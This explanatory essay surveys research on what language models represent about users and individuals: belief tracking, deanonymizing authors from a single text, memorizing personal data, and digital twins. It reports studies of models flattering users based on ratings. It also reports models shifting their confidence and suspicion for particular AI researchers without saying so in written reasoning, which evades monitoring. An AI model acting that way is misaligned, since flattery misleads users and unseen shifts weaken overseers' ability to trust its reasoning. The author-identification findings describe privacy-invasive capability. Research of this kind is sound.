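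*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how three LLMs, the largest with 405 billion weights, answer questions about simpler stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The LLM has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If the story gives Carla no way of seeing what Bob did, the right answer about her belief of what is in Bob's container is "unknown".

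The researchers found that the models store something like an order number with each character, container and drink. At the word "coffee", for example, the activations record that this drink goes with the second character and the second container. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their numbers to find the matching drink's order number, then uses that number to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback* because the model returns to information it stored at an earlier word.

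The researchers tested this account by copying activations between stories. In a second story, Carla came first and poured tea. They took the activations at the end of that story's prompt and put them into the original, where the right answer was "coffee". If the activations contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea". If they contained only the number for "first drink", it should have answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. Copying from the middle layers of the 70-billion-weight Llama model produced "beer", and copying from late layers produced "tea". "Beer" wasn't the right answer to either story, so it is hard to explain that result without a stored order number.

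This part of the mechanism doesn't require any representation of a mind. Carla's belief about a container she filled herself matches what is in it, so the model only has to remember who poured what. Belief matters in stories that state whether one character can see the other. In those stories, the model attaches a further tag to the sentence about who can see whom, which affects what it retrieves later. When the researchers copied in the tag from a story in which the character could see the other, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

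These results are good evidence that the models keep track of who has access to which information in two-character stories with a fixed form. The main experiments all used 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but don't measure how often it fails. The mechanism also resembles the way LLMs track objects in boxes, where the model gathers the relevant information only when it reaches the question.

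Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether LLMs have a general ability to represent people's mental states. If they do, they should also use it for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, those that did better on theory-of-mind tests also did better on pragmatic ones (a correlation of 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than general language tests did, which suggests that the correlation isn't only due to some models being better at everything.

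In 20 of the models, they then looked for units that respond differently to stories about minds and to similar stories without them. Some stories were about a man whose keys someone had moved while he was out, and the matching ones were about a printed timetable that had gone out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only the man has a false belief. Switching off units chosen this way, up to 1% of a model's total, made the model worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics.

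The effect specific to these units was small. Switching them off lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, only 0.06 more than switching off the same number of unresponsive units. It also harmed the model's ability to track objects in boxes about as much. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, but it fits a more modest explanation equally well. The units may help the model keep track of where people and objects are, which theory-of-mind tests require.

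Tracking a character's beliefs is also different from tracking the user's. A story states what Carla saw, but users seldom list what they know and may never mention a mistaken belief behind their question. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) points out that research on the mechanisms of theory of mind has concentrated on third-person stories. Studies of users have mostly dealt with stable traits such as gender and country. It remains largely unknown whether a chatbot keeps an up-to-date record of what its user believes during a conversation.

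### Help, flattery and bias

A chatbot that has inferred that its user lives in France can give an exchange rate in euros without being asked. The same ability can harm users. Choi and colleagues describe how developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a chatbot for suiting its answers to the person rating them. A chatbot can get a better rating by explaining something at the right level, but also by agreeing with a mistaken opinion or giving a wrong answer to someone who is unlikely to check it. An accurate model of the user makes all of these easier. Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether users would approve of how the chatbot adjusted its answer if they knew about it.

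The evidence for bias is much more direct than the evidence for flattery. Several of these studies changed a user's apparent gender or wealth and found that the model's advice changed. None of them changed the model's estimate of the user's beliefs and then measured whether it agreed with the user more. It is reasonable to hypothesize that models flatter users based on what they represent about them, but models could also flatter everyone alike, without representing anything about the particular user.

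One remedy is to show users what the model assumes about them. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays the probes' readings of a user's age, gender, education and economic status during a conversation and lets the user change them. In a test with 19 people, the readings were right 78% of the time after six turns. They were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance. Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns. Participants liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

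Correcting a wrong assumption seems to be easier than stopping models from making one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards the identity a user had stated, that identity became the model's most likely description of the user in at least 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Steering too strongly made the models answer with only the group's name. When users had stated no identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", but the models' answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

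## What can a model know about a particular individual?

The assumptions a chatbot makes from a name, a job or a hobby fit many people, but a model can also hold information about one person, such as Rosa Marin, the imaginary delivery driver. It may have facts about her in its weights, or in its context if someone has supplied a file or an assistant has kept notes on her. If she has published a lot of writing, it may also recognize her as the author of a new text. Only files and notes work equally well for someone who has left no public trace.

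### Facts stored in the weights

Outsiders can rarely tell how often an LLM's training data mentioned a given person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, plus a work city that depended on the employer. They turned these facts into six-sentence biographies and trained a model on all of them. Then they trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

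When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Larger models and more than a thousand passes over the same text didn't solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Probes showed why. With single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to the details that came before it, such as the combination of birth date and university, so a question that contained only the person's name gave it little of the information it relied on. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. With varied biographies, the probes could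 read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared, so the model had attached the facts to the name itself.

Data about other people also mattered. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called "celebrities", with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. How easily a model can retrieve facts about an obscure person thus depends partly on whether its training data describes better-known people in a similar format.

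### How many people would fit?

A follow-up by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They counted in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N options takes log₂ N bits. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and a university chosen from 300 takes about 8. With two possible pronouns, 200 birth cities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, each invented person comes to

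log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The work city adds nothing, because the employer determines it.

The models stored about 2 bits per weight if each fact came up 1,000 times in training, in any wording, and about 1 bit per weight if it came up 100 times. Leaving aside the names themselves, a model with 7 billion weights that stored nothing else could therefore hold

(7 billion × 2) / 47.6 ≈ 294 million people

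at 1,000 exposures, and half as many at 100. A profile this thin of all 8 billion people alive would need about 190 billion weights, which is well within the size of the largest current models. A record of 100,000 bits per person, about 2,000 times as detailed, would need 400 trillion.

Other experiments have found capacities above and below 2 bits per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which can only be memorized, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for models that had to memorize random labels. At these capacities, the 7-billion-weight model could store information about 120 million to 530 million people.

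For most people, what a model can learn is limited more by how often they appear in the training text than by the model's storage capacity. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven-eighths of the training text from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never came up. The models learned almost nothing about the people in this pool. The extra text also cut the amount stored about the people the models were supposed to learn, by a factor of up to 20 when each had 100 exposures. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to about a factor of two. Someone whose name appears on a handful of web pages is probably closer to the people in the pool than to those with 100 exposures.

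Models can still repeat some private details word for word. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models. Given the text just before each one, a version with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest version reproduced 2.7%. This is a privacy problem, but as with the recited biographies, a model that can complete a passage containing Rosa's phone number may be unable to give the number when asked for it by her name.

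Tests on full-sized models also show that less prominent people are harder to recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models about computer scientists outside AI. A correct answer had to give both the person's field and a real detail, such as the title of a paper. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably answer for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, the share of the study's 1,311 factual questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (R² of 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, so better training methods had not made up for having fewer weights.

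However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model hasn't stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage up to the point where each fact appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't consistently answer ordinary questions about 26–34% of them. Obscure subjects were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% for the most-visited pages. With written reasoning, the models recalled many of the facts they had missed. But even the least-visited pages cover subjects notable enough for Wikipedia, so we can infer little from these results about people who don't have a page.

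### Recognizing a writer

A model may also work out who someone is from what they write. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. These traits narrow down who wrote a text without naming anyone.

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column (Piper 2026, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*). It also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other writers. A friend got the same result on his own computer, so Claude can't simply have read her account details. Claude often gave nonsensical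 reasons for its guesses.

Other writers soon reported the same thing. *Claude knows who you are*, a blog post from the following day, was by someone who claimed to be one of the most minor Internet personalities to have written anything online. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that the columnist Megan McArdle gave Claude an unpublished novel and her eulogy for her mother, and it named her from both.

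Claude couldn't name Piper's friends who had published little, although for one of them it guessed Piper and another member of the same private chat group. When a reader repeated her test, Claude at first gave only wrong names, most of them from a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. Without the list, it named Piper every time. Another user had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from the subject matter rather than the style. Some people whom the previous version had named found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused more often or guessed wrong.

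One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude might name her because she is known for playing this guessing game with AI models. That would also explain why her name came up for a friend's messages. Reports from individual writers can't rule out this explanation, and people are more likely to publish striking successes.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) largely answered the objection with 18,677 texts. Most were peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that one of the researchers had helped to run. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, and very few of the reviewers can be famous for guessing games. From a single review, without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right one of the 3,342 reviewers 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 49% of the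 time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, only 5%.

The models did much worse on people who had written less. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the author of recent Reddit comments and short stories, grouped by the author's exposure. Exposure is the number of times a Reddit user had posted in the same forum over the past year, or the number of ratings a story author's books had on Goodreads, a book-review site.

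| | Least exposed | In between | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 2% (no posts) | 13% (1–50 posts) | 69% (over 500 posts) |
| Stories | 4% (no profile) | 50% (1,000–10,000 ratings) | 100% (over 10,000 ratings) |

Whether a model can name someone seems to depend more on that person's share of the training data than on fame in the usual sense, though outsiders can't inspect the data to check. Among the conference reviewers, citation counts hardly predicted whether Fable 5.2 would name someone (a correlation of 0.11). A better predictor was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major conference in a public collection of training text (0.31). Fable 5.2 also named 79% of the commenters in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because AI developers collect more text about programming.

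Desai and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether the model would identify an author was its own rating of how familiar it was with that person. They gave it only the person's name and asked for a rating from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On the recently published texts, someone who acted only on guesses in which the model put its confidence at 25% or higher would have been right 87% of the time.

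### Style, subject or both?

A model can use a text's topic and citations, as well as its writing style, to identify the author. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to suggest two researchers who worked on the topic of each of 34 recent papers on language technology. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded 76% of the time. Among published reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work, an obvious clue, and 17% of those who didn't.

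Style still helps Opus 5.5 identify authors. When another AI rewrote texts to disguise the author, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on private reviews contributed by members of the research team and their colleagues. Rewriting gave little protection to the 34 authors Opus 5.5 was most familiar with. The model named 32 of them from their original stories and an average of 27.5 from the rewritten ones.

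More reasoning made the most difference for people the model was only slightly familiar with. Fable 5.2's success rate on such Reddit users rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, while its rate on very familiar users stayed just under 90%. Calderon and colleagues saw a similar pattern with obscure Wikipedia facts. In both cases, the weights seem to contain faint traces of information that models often miss when they answer quickly.

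Recognizing someone is different from having a predictive model of them, but one experiment comes closer to testing for such a model. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and the name of a forum. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. It attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 45% of the users it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the users who met neither condition. The weights must therefore contain something about how certain people write that the model can use both to produce text and to recognize it. However, the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so both steps may rely on a caricature that the person's friends wouldn't recognize. The experiment also didn't test whether the comments expressed opinions the person would hold.

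### Files and memory in the context

A model can use a fact in its context without having seen it hundreds of times in training. If an assistant's notes include one mention of Rosa's nut allergy, the model can use it in its next answer. Some assistants collect such information automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts a logged-in user's email address in the context and can add facts about the user to memory files over time.

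In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce on what models do with this information, which they call user awareness. They gave Claude 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI; actors, athletes and other celebrities; invented names with the same employers as the AI group; and invented names with ordinary jobs.

When the memory file gave a name and professional background, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific public achievements for 61–71% of the famous users. The file didn't mention these achievements, so they came from the model's weights. A short memory file can therefore lead a model to recall much more information about a person, if the weights contain it. With only an email address, Claude was less certain who the user was.

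The researchers then tested whether the user's identity affected tasks where it should have been irrelevant. When the user was well known in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average shifts are tiny, but a few people produced much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, far outside the range for ordinary users. Claude also treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Its written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials, so anyone monitoring that reasoning would usually miss the effect.

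Claude seems to respond partly to a person's employer and partly to their name. Invented people with jobs at AI organizations shifted Claude's confidence in its own behaviour in the same direction as the famous researchers did, though less. Actors and athletes left it almost unchanged, so fame alone doesn't explain these shifts.

A repeat of the study on another model, GLM-5.2, makes the role of personal knowledge less clear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift, and Askell ranked only 45th. An invented person with an email address at an AI safety organization ranked second. The model can't have known anything about that person, so a large shift for one identity is weak evidence that a model is drawing on knowledge of the individual. With 280 identities, some will also rank high by chance.

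### People without a public record

None of these studies measured what a model knows about a real person who has published almost nothing. The ordinary users in the Transluce study were invented, so the weights couldn't contain any facts about them. Even the least active Reddit users had just posted a comment, and some may have written a lot in other forums. The best evidence on people with hardly any public writing is Piper's informal test on her friends.

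A later model may also name someone an earlier one could not. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named 31% of the Reddit commenters, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote about 8% of the comments from users it had rated as unfamiliar.

It is also unclear how often models recognize people without being asked. Piper concluded that Claude knows whom it is talking to within a few exchanges, but she asked for a name outright, as did Desai and colleagues. A model that can identify an author on request may not do so while helping the same person with a recipe.

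For most people, then, nearly all the specific information an assistant has probably comes from the context. The memory files in the Transluce study contained little more than a name and a line about the person's work, while a real assistant might accumulate notes for years. So the study can't show how a model would treat someone when its only information about them came from a long file of notes, or how accurate its picture of them would be.

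## How well does a model given one person's data predict that person?

Researchers have built digital twins, which are LLMs that answer questions in place of one real person. They used much more data about each person than the short notes in the Transluce study. The data may include a long interview, hundreds of survey answers or a collection of social media posts. The researchers ask the real person the same questions and compare each answer with the twin's.

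### Almost as consistent as the person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results, from AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. The researchers have since redone the study with a newer model. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then took a personality test, played games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

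The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 one participant's data at a time and asked it to choose that person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. The data never included the participant's answer to the question being asked, and the researchers dropped 27 questions that resembled ones from the interview. The model chose the participant's answer 60.4% of the time when given only demographic facts such as age, gender and race. It reached 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the participant's other survey answers and 72.8% with both.

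When asked again, the participants gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. Relative to that consistency, the twins given both interviews and surveys scored 92%, compared with 76% for those given only demographics. In an earlier version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the figures were 86% for both, 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 74% for demographics.

### The same people, new studies

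Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They used most of each person's answers to build a model of that person, called a digital twin, and had it predict the rest. The twins' accuracy was about 72%, which is 88% as high as people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

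Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies with members of the same panel and their twins, reported in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and news sharing. Each twin had about 128,000 characters of data about the person it represented.

Accuracy was again high, at 74.8%, but random answers scored 62.9%. This measure gives partial credit, so a prediction of 6 scores 83% if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Peng and colleagues also checked, one question at a time, whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197, where 0 means the two sets of answers were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together exactly.

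In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. They similarly found that digital twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving little information about which people differed from the average.

### A good score without the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how the same twins can have high accuracy and a low correlation. Suppose a survey asks delivery drivers how much they enjoy their work, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer, called the item mean, is 60, and one driver, Rosa, answers 75. A program that predicts 60 for every driver misses Rosa's answer by 15 points, so its accuracy for her is 85 out of 100. But it uses no information about Rosa, and it can't tell which drivers will answer higher than others.

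Ahn and colleagues compared this simple prediction, the item mean, with LLM predictions on four datasets. The item mean was more accurate on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On the Twin-2K-500 questions it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%. The comparison slightly favors the item mean, because calculating it requires other people's answers, which the LLM didn't have. But it shows that a twin can get a high score without using any information about the individual.

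A correlation can mislead in the same way if researchers compute it across one person's answers instead of across people. Most people score higher on some personality traits than on others, so a twin based only on the averages will rank the traits roughly correctly for nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's group computed correlations this way. This probably explains why the demographic twins in that study reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits, although their average error of 0.65 on a five-point scale was no better than that from always guessing the sample average. With interviews and surveys, the error fell to 0.47, so those twins did have information about the individual.

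### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues measure that information directly by subtracting the item mean from both the person's answer and the twin's prediction. Rosa's deviation is +15. If her twin predicts 64, its predicted deviation is +4. The researchers correlate the predicted deviations with the real ones over all people and questions, then square the correlation to get the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

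No twin could explain all of it, because some of Rosa's 15 points may be chance, and next month she might answer 70. Ahn and colleagues therefore divide an answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general deviation + question-specific deviation + noise

If Rosa would average 72 over many repetitions of this question, 12 of her 15 points above average are stable and 3 are noise. If she also tends to answer every question 2 points above average, the other 10 stable points are specific to how she feels about her work.

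The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions to estimate the size of each part.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation around the item mean | How much of it the LLM recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General | 6.4% | about a third |
| Question-specific | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | none (unpredictable) |

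The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, the most that any predictor could explain. The twins explained 5.28%. People's own earlier answers would explain about 37% (the square of the 0.612 correlation between the two occasions), which is below the maximum because those answers also contain noise. Most of what the twins miss is therefore a lasting feature of how each person responds to particular questions.

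### What more data adds

The 19 studies also show the effect of giving the LLM more data about each person. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes the table's accuracy figures from Peng and colleagues' work. Ahn and colleagues calculated the last column from 133 of the questions.

| What the LLM received about the person | Accuracy | Deviation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.10% |
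| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 2.19% |
| Full survey record | 74.8% | 4.44% |

Giving the model a person's full record instead of demographics doubled the explained deviation but barely changed accuracy. The gain is small but real, since the explained deviation fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036% when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else. The record made a large difference on some questions, such as one about lacking control, where it raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

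The records contain more information than the LLM used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, the method also used for the map probes of Llama-2, to the same records. It explained 9.00% of the deviation in the 19 studies, about twice as much as the LLM, and 15.35% on the Twin-2K-500 questions, nearly three times as much.

The regression had an advantage over the LLM because it was trained on other participants' answers to each question. It could learn, for example, that people with low trust scores tended to dislike hiring algorithms in this study, while the LLM had to infer such connections from general knowledge. Peng and colleagues found that a different machine-learning method needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and that its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people. The twins are therefore better suited than a regression to questions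 that nobody has answered yet.

Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, made twins' predictions differ more from person to person, but on new questions those differences matched the real people less well. When GPT-4.1 was trained on panel members' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread of human answers. But the question-specific deviation it recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the total variation. For a smaller model tested on the Twin-2K-500 questions, that figure fell from 5.67% to 0.52%.

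Another LLM, trained on 170 social science studies, explained 7.57% of the deviation in those studies but only 0.73% in 40 other studies. An LLM without this training explained 1.77% in those 40.

Fine-tuning did help when Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. With interviews and surveys in the context, the model's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version trained with demographics alone reached 62.2%. Like the regression, the better version had learned how each question relates to the rest of a person's data. Results from the other fine-tuned models suggest that this knowledge doesn't carry over well to new questions.

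### Answering as a typical person

Suchecki and Florès (2026) argue in *Answering the persona, not the person* that when a twin's data don't settle a question, it answers as a typical person with the same profile would. They built 14,000 twins from a European survey covering 28 countries. Each profile had 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values such as wealth, tradition and caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, trust and religion.

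Suchecki and Florès used the real answers to estimate the expected answer for each profile. The twins' answers correlated with this expected answer at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, while the real people's answers correlated with it at 0.44. The twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The profile explained 19% of the variation in the real answers and about 70% in the twins'. Among ten women with almost identical profiles, for example, some would worry a great deal about climate change and others hardly at all, but their twins would mostly give similar answers.

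Asking the same twin repeatedly didn't restore the missing variety, because differences between runs of GPT-5-mini amounted to only 12% of the variation among real people that the profile left unexplained.

The low correlation with individuals is partly unavoidable, since even the estimated expected answer correlates only 0.44 with people's actual answers. The profiles also left out people's other political and social opinions, so these results apply more to profiles with little information than to twins with long records. In Park and colleagues' study, longer records made twins less generic. Twins given demographic data matched a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the actual person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched that simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

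### When the data bear on the question

Park and colleagues' twins also did well against a simple baseline. Choosing the most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time, so demographics added almost nothing. If that score is the floor and people's own consistency is the ceiling, the twins with both interviews and surveys recovered

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

of the gap. Twins with interviews alone recovered half of it, and demographic twins about 5%. These shares aren't comparable with Ahn and colleagues' "tenth", because they count matching choices instead of variation. Even so, two-thirds is far too much to attribute to knowing the typical answer.

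The studies most likely differ because some used data more closely related to the questions. Ahn and colleagues found a sharp contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about which policies people support, the question-specific deviation that the LLM recovered amounted to 13.4% of the total variation. On 29 other questions it amounted to 0.4%, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. A record that includes someone's party and ideology is a good guide to the policies they support, but it may contain nothing about how they would respond to an unfamiliar product. However, Peng and colleagues' twins did worse than average on political subjects.

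In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. The twins built from surveys had the participant's other answers to the same survey. A newer model may also have helped. The newest model Ahn and colleagues tested on the 19 studies was Gemini 3 Pro, which is older than Opus 5.5.

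Kinzinger and Hartmann also got strong results from closely related data. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey with more than 900 answers per person, and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the average in the 19 studies. The survey covers subjects such as employment, family and household equipment, where one answer often limits what the others can be. Predictions improved as the twins received more answers, but the last quarter of the data added much less than the rest.

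Richer data may also make twins more similarly accurate across groups of people. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 points when the model was given only demographics and 2.7 points when it was given interviews and surveys.

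This evidence reasonably supports using twins to predict someone's answers on subjects close to those they have already discussed. Four of Park's group now have a stake in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. The group collected the data before either company existed but revised the study afterwards, so a repeat by researchers without such a stake would be valuable.

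### Relevant data and more data

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each two-hour interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of conversation, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs Facebook posts that 125 people had written for their own purposes rather than for researchers, averaging about 870 words per person. The models then completed a personality questionnaire as each person. Their answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without any text. GPT-4's average error on openness was only 0.50 on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. This pattern would be expected if the model assumed that nearly everyone was open to new experiences.

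Adding a person's posts piece by piece sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. This test used only the six longest collections of posts for GPT-4, and a single collection to compare all four models, which are now old. The result is weak evidence that longer text doesn't help in general, but it fits the view that relevance matters more than length. Facebook posts may reveal little about a person's life or opinions, which interviewers ask about.

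Reorganizing the same data can improve predictions slightly. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had an LLM rewrite 100 people's survey records as three profiles: who the person is, how they make decisions and what they value. Two small models were more accurate with the profiles than with the raw records, by 1.27 and 1.19 points. Most of the gain came from the profile of what people value, and most of it was on questions about whether they would buy a product at a given price. Letting the LLM speculate more freely when it wrote the profiles made no detectable difference.

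For the purchase questions, the system in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) proposed traits that might matter, tested each on 20 people and 20 products, and kept two: reluctance to spend and a taste for unusual brands. It then replaced each person's record with seven answers about those traits and a written rule for using them. On 30 new people and 20 new products, this raised a small model's accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3%. Measured against the same people's answers in a later survey, its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. Larger models with the full record were not detectably more accurate than the small model with seven answers, but people gave the same answer again 85% of the time.

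Some of this gain may come from a better general rule about what people buy rather than from knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues also trained a decision tree on the seven answers and facts about the products. It was right 65.8% of the time, whether or not they shuffled the answers among people. The accuracy of a tree that used scores for the two traits fell 3.3 points when they shuffled the scores, so the scores did carry some personal information. They don't report a shuffled test for the LLM itself. When they tried the same approach on questions about cognitive biases, they detected no personal information.

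### What people say and what they do

Interviews and surveys didn't help Park and colleagues' twins predict what people did with real money. The participants played five games, including one where they decided how much money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic twins, 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice every time. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so their behavior was at least partly consistent.

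With or without the extra data, the twins' average choices were closer to the highest-earning ones than people's were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how their values affect what they do when being generous means giving something up. They propose adding records of observed behaviour, such as everyday computer use. Population registers and health records also document what happened to people rather than what they say about themselves.

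## How predictable do long records make a person's life?

A digital twin only has to answer a question now, but a forecast of someone's life has to account for years of events that haven't happened yet. Researchers have tested such forecasts with long-running surveys and with government and medical records, some of which cover a whole country.

### Thirteen thousand facts about each family

One American study has followed thousands of families who had a child around the year 2000. Its researchers questioned parents, teachers and the children about subjects such as income, relationships, school and neighbourhood. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes.

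One outcome was the child's average school grade at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information per family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best model reached an R² of 0.19 on families left out of the training data. This means its squared errors were 19% smaller than those from guessing the average grade for every child, and its typical error was only about 10% smaller.

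Across the six outcomes, the best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark model. The error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the method, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much with the same data.

### Where the errors come from

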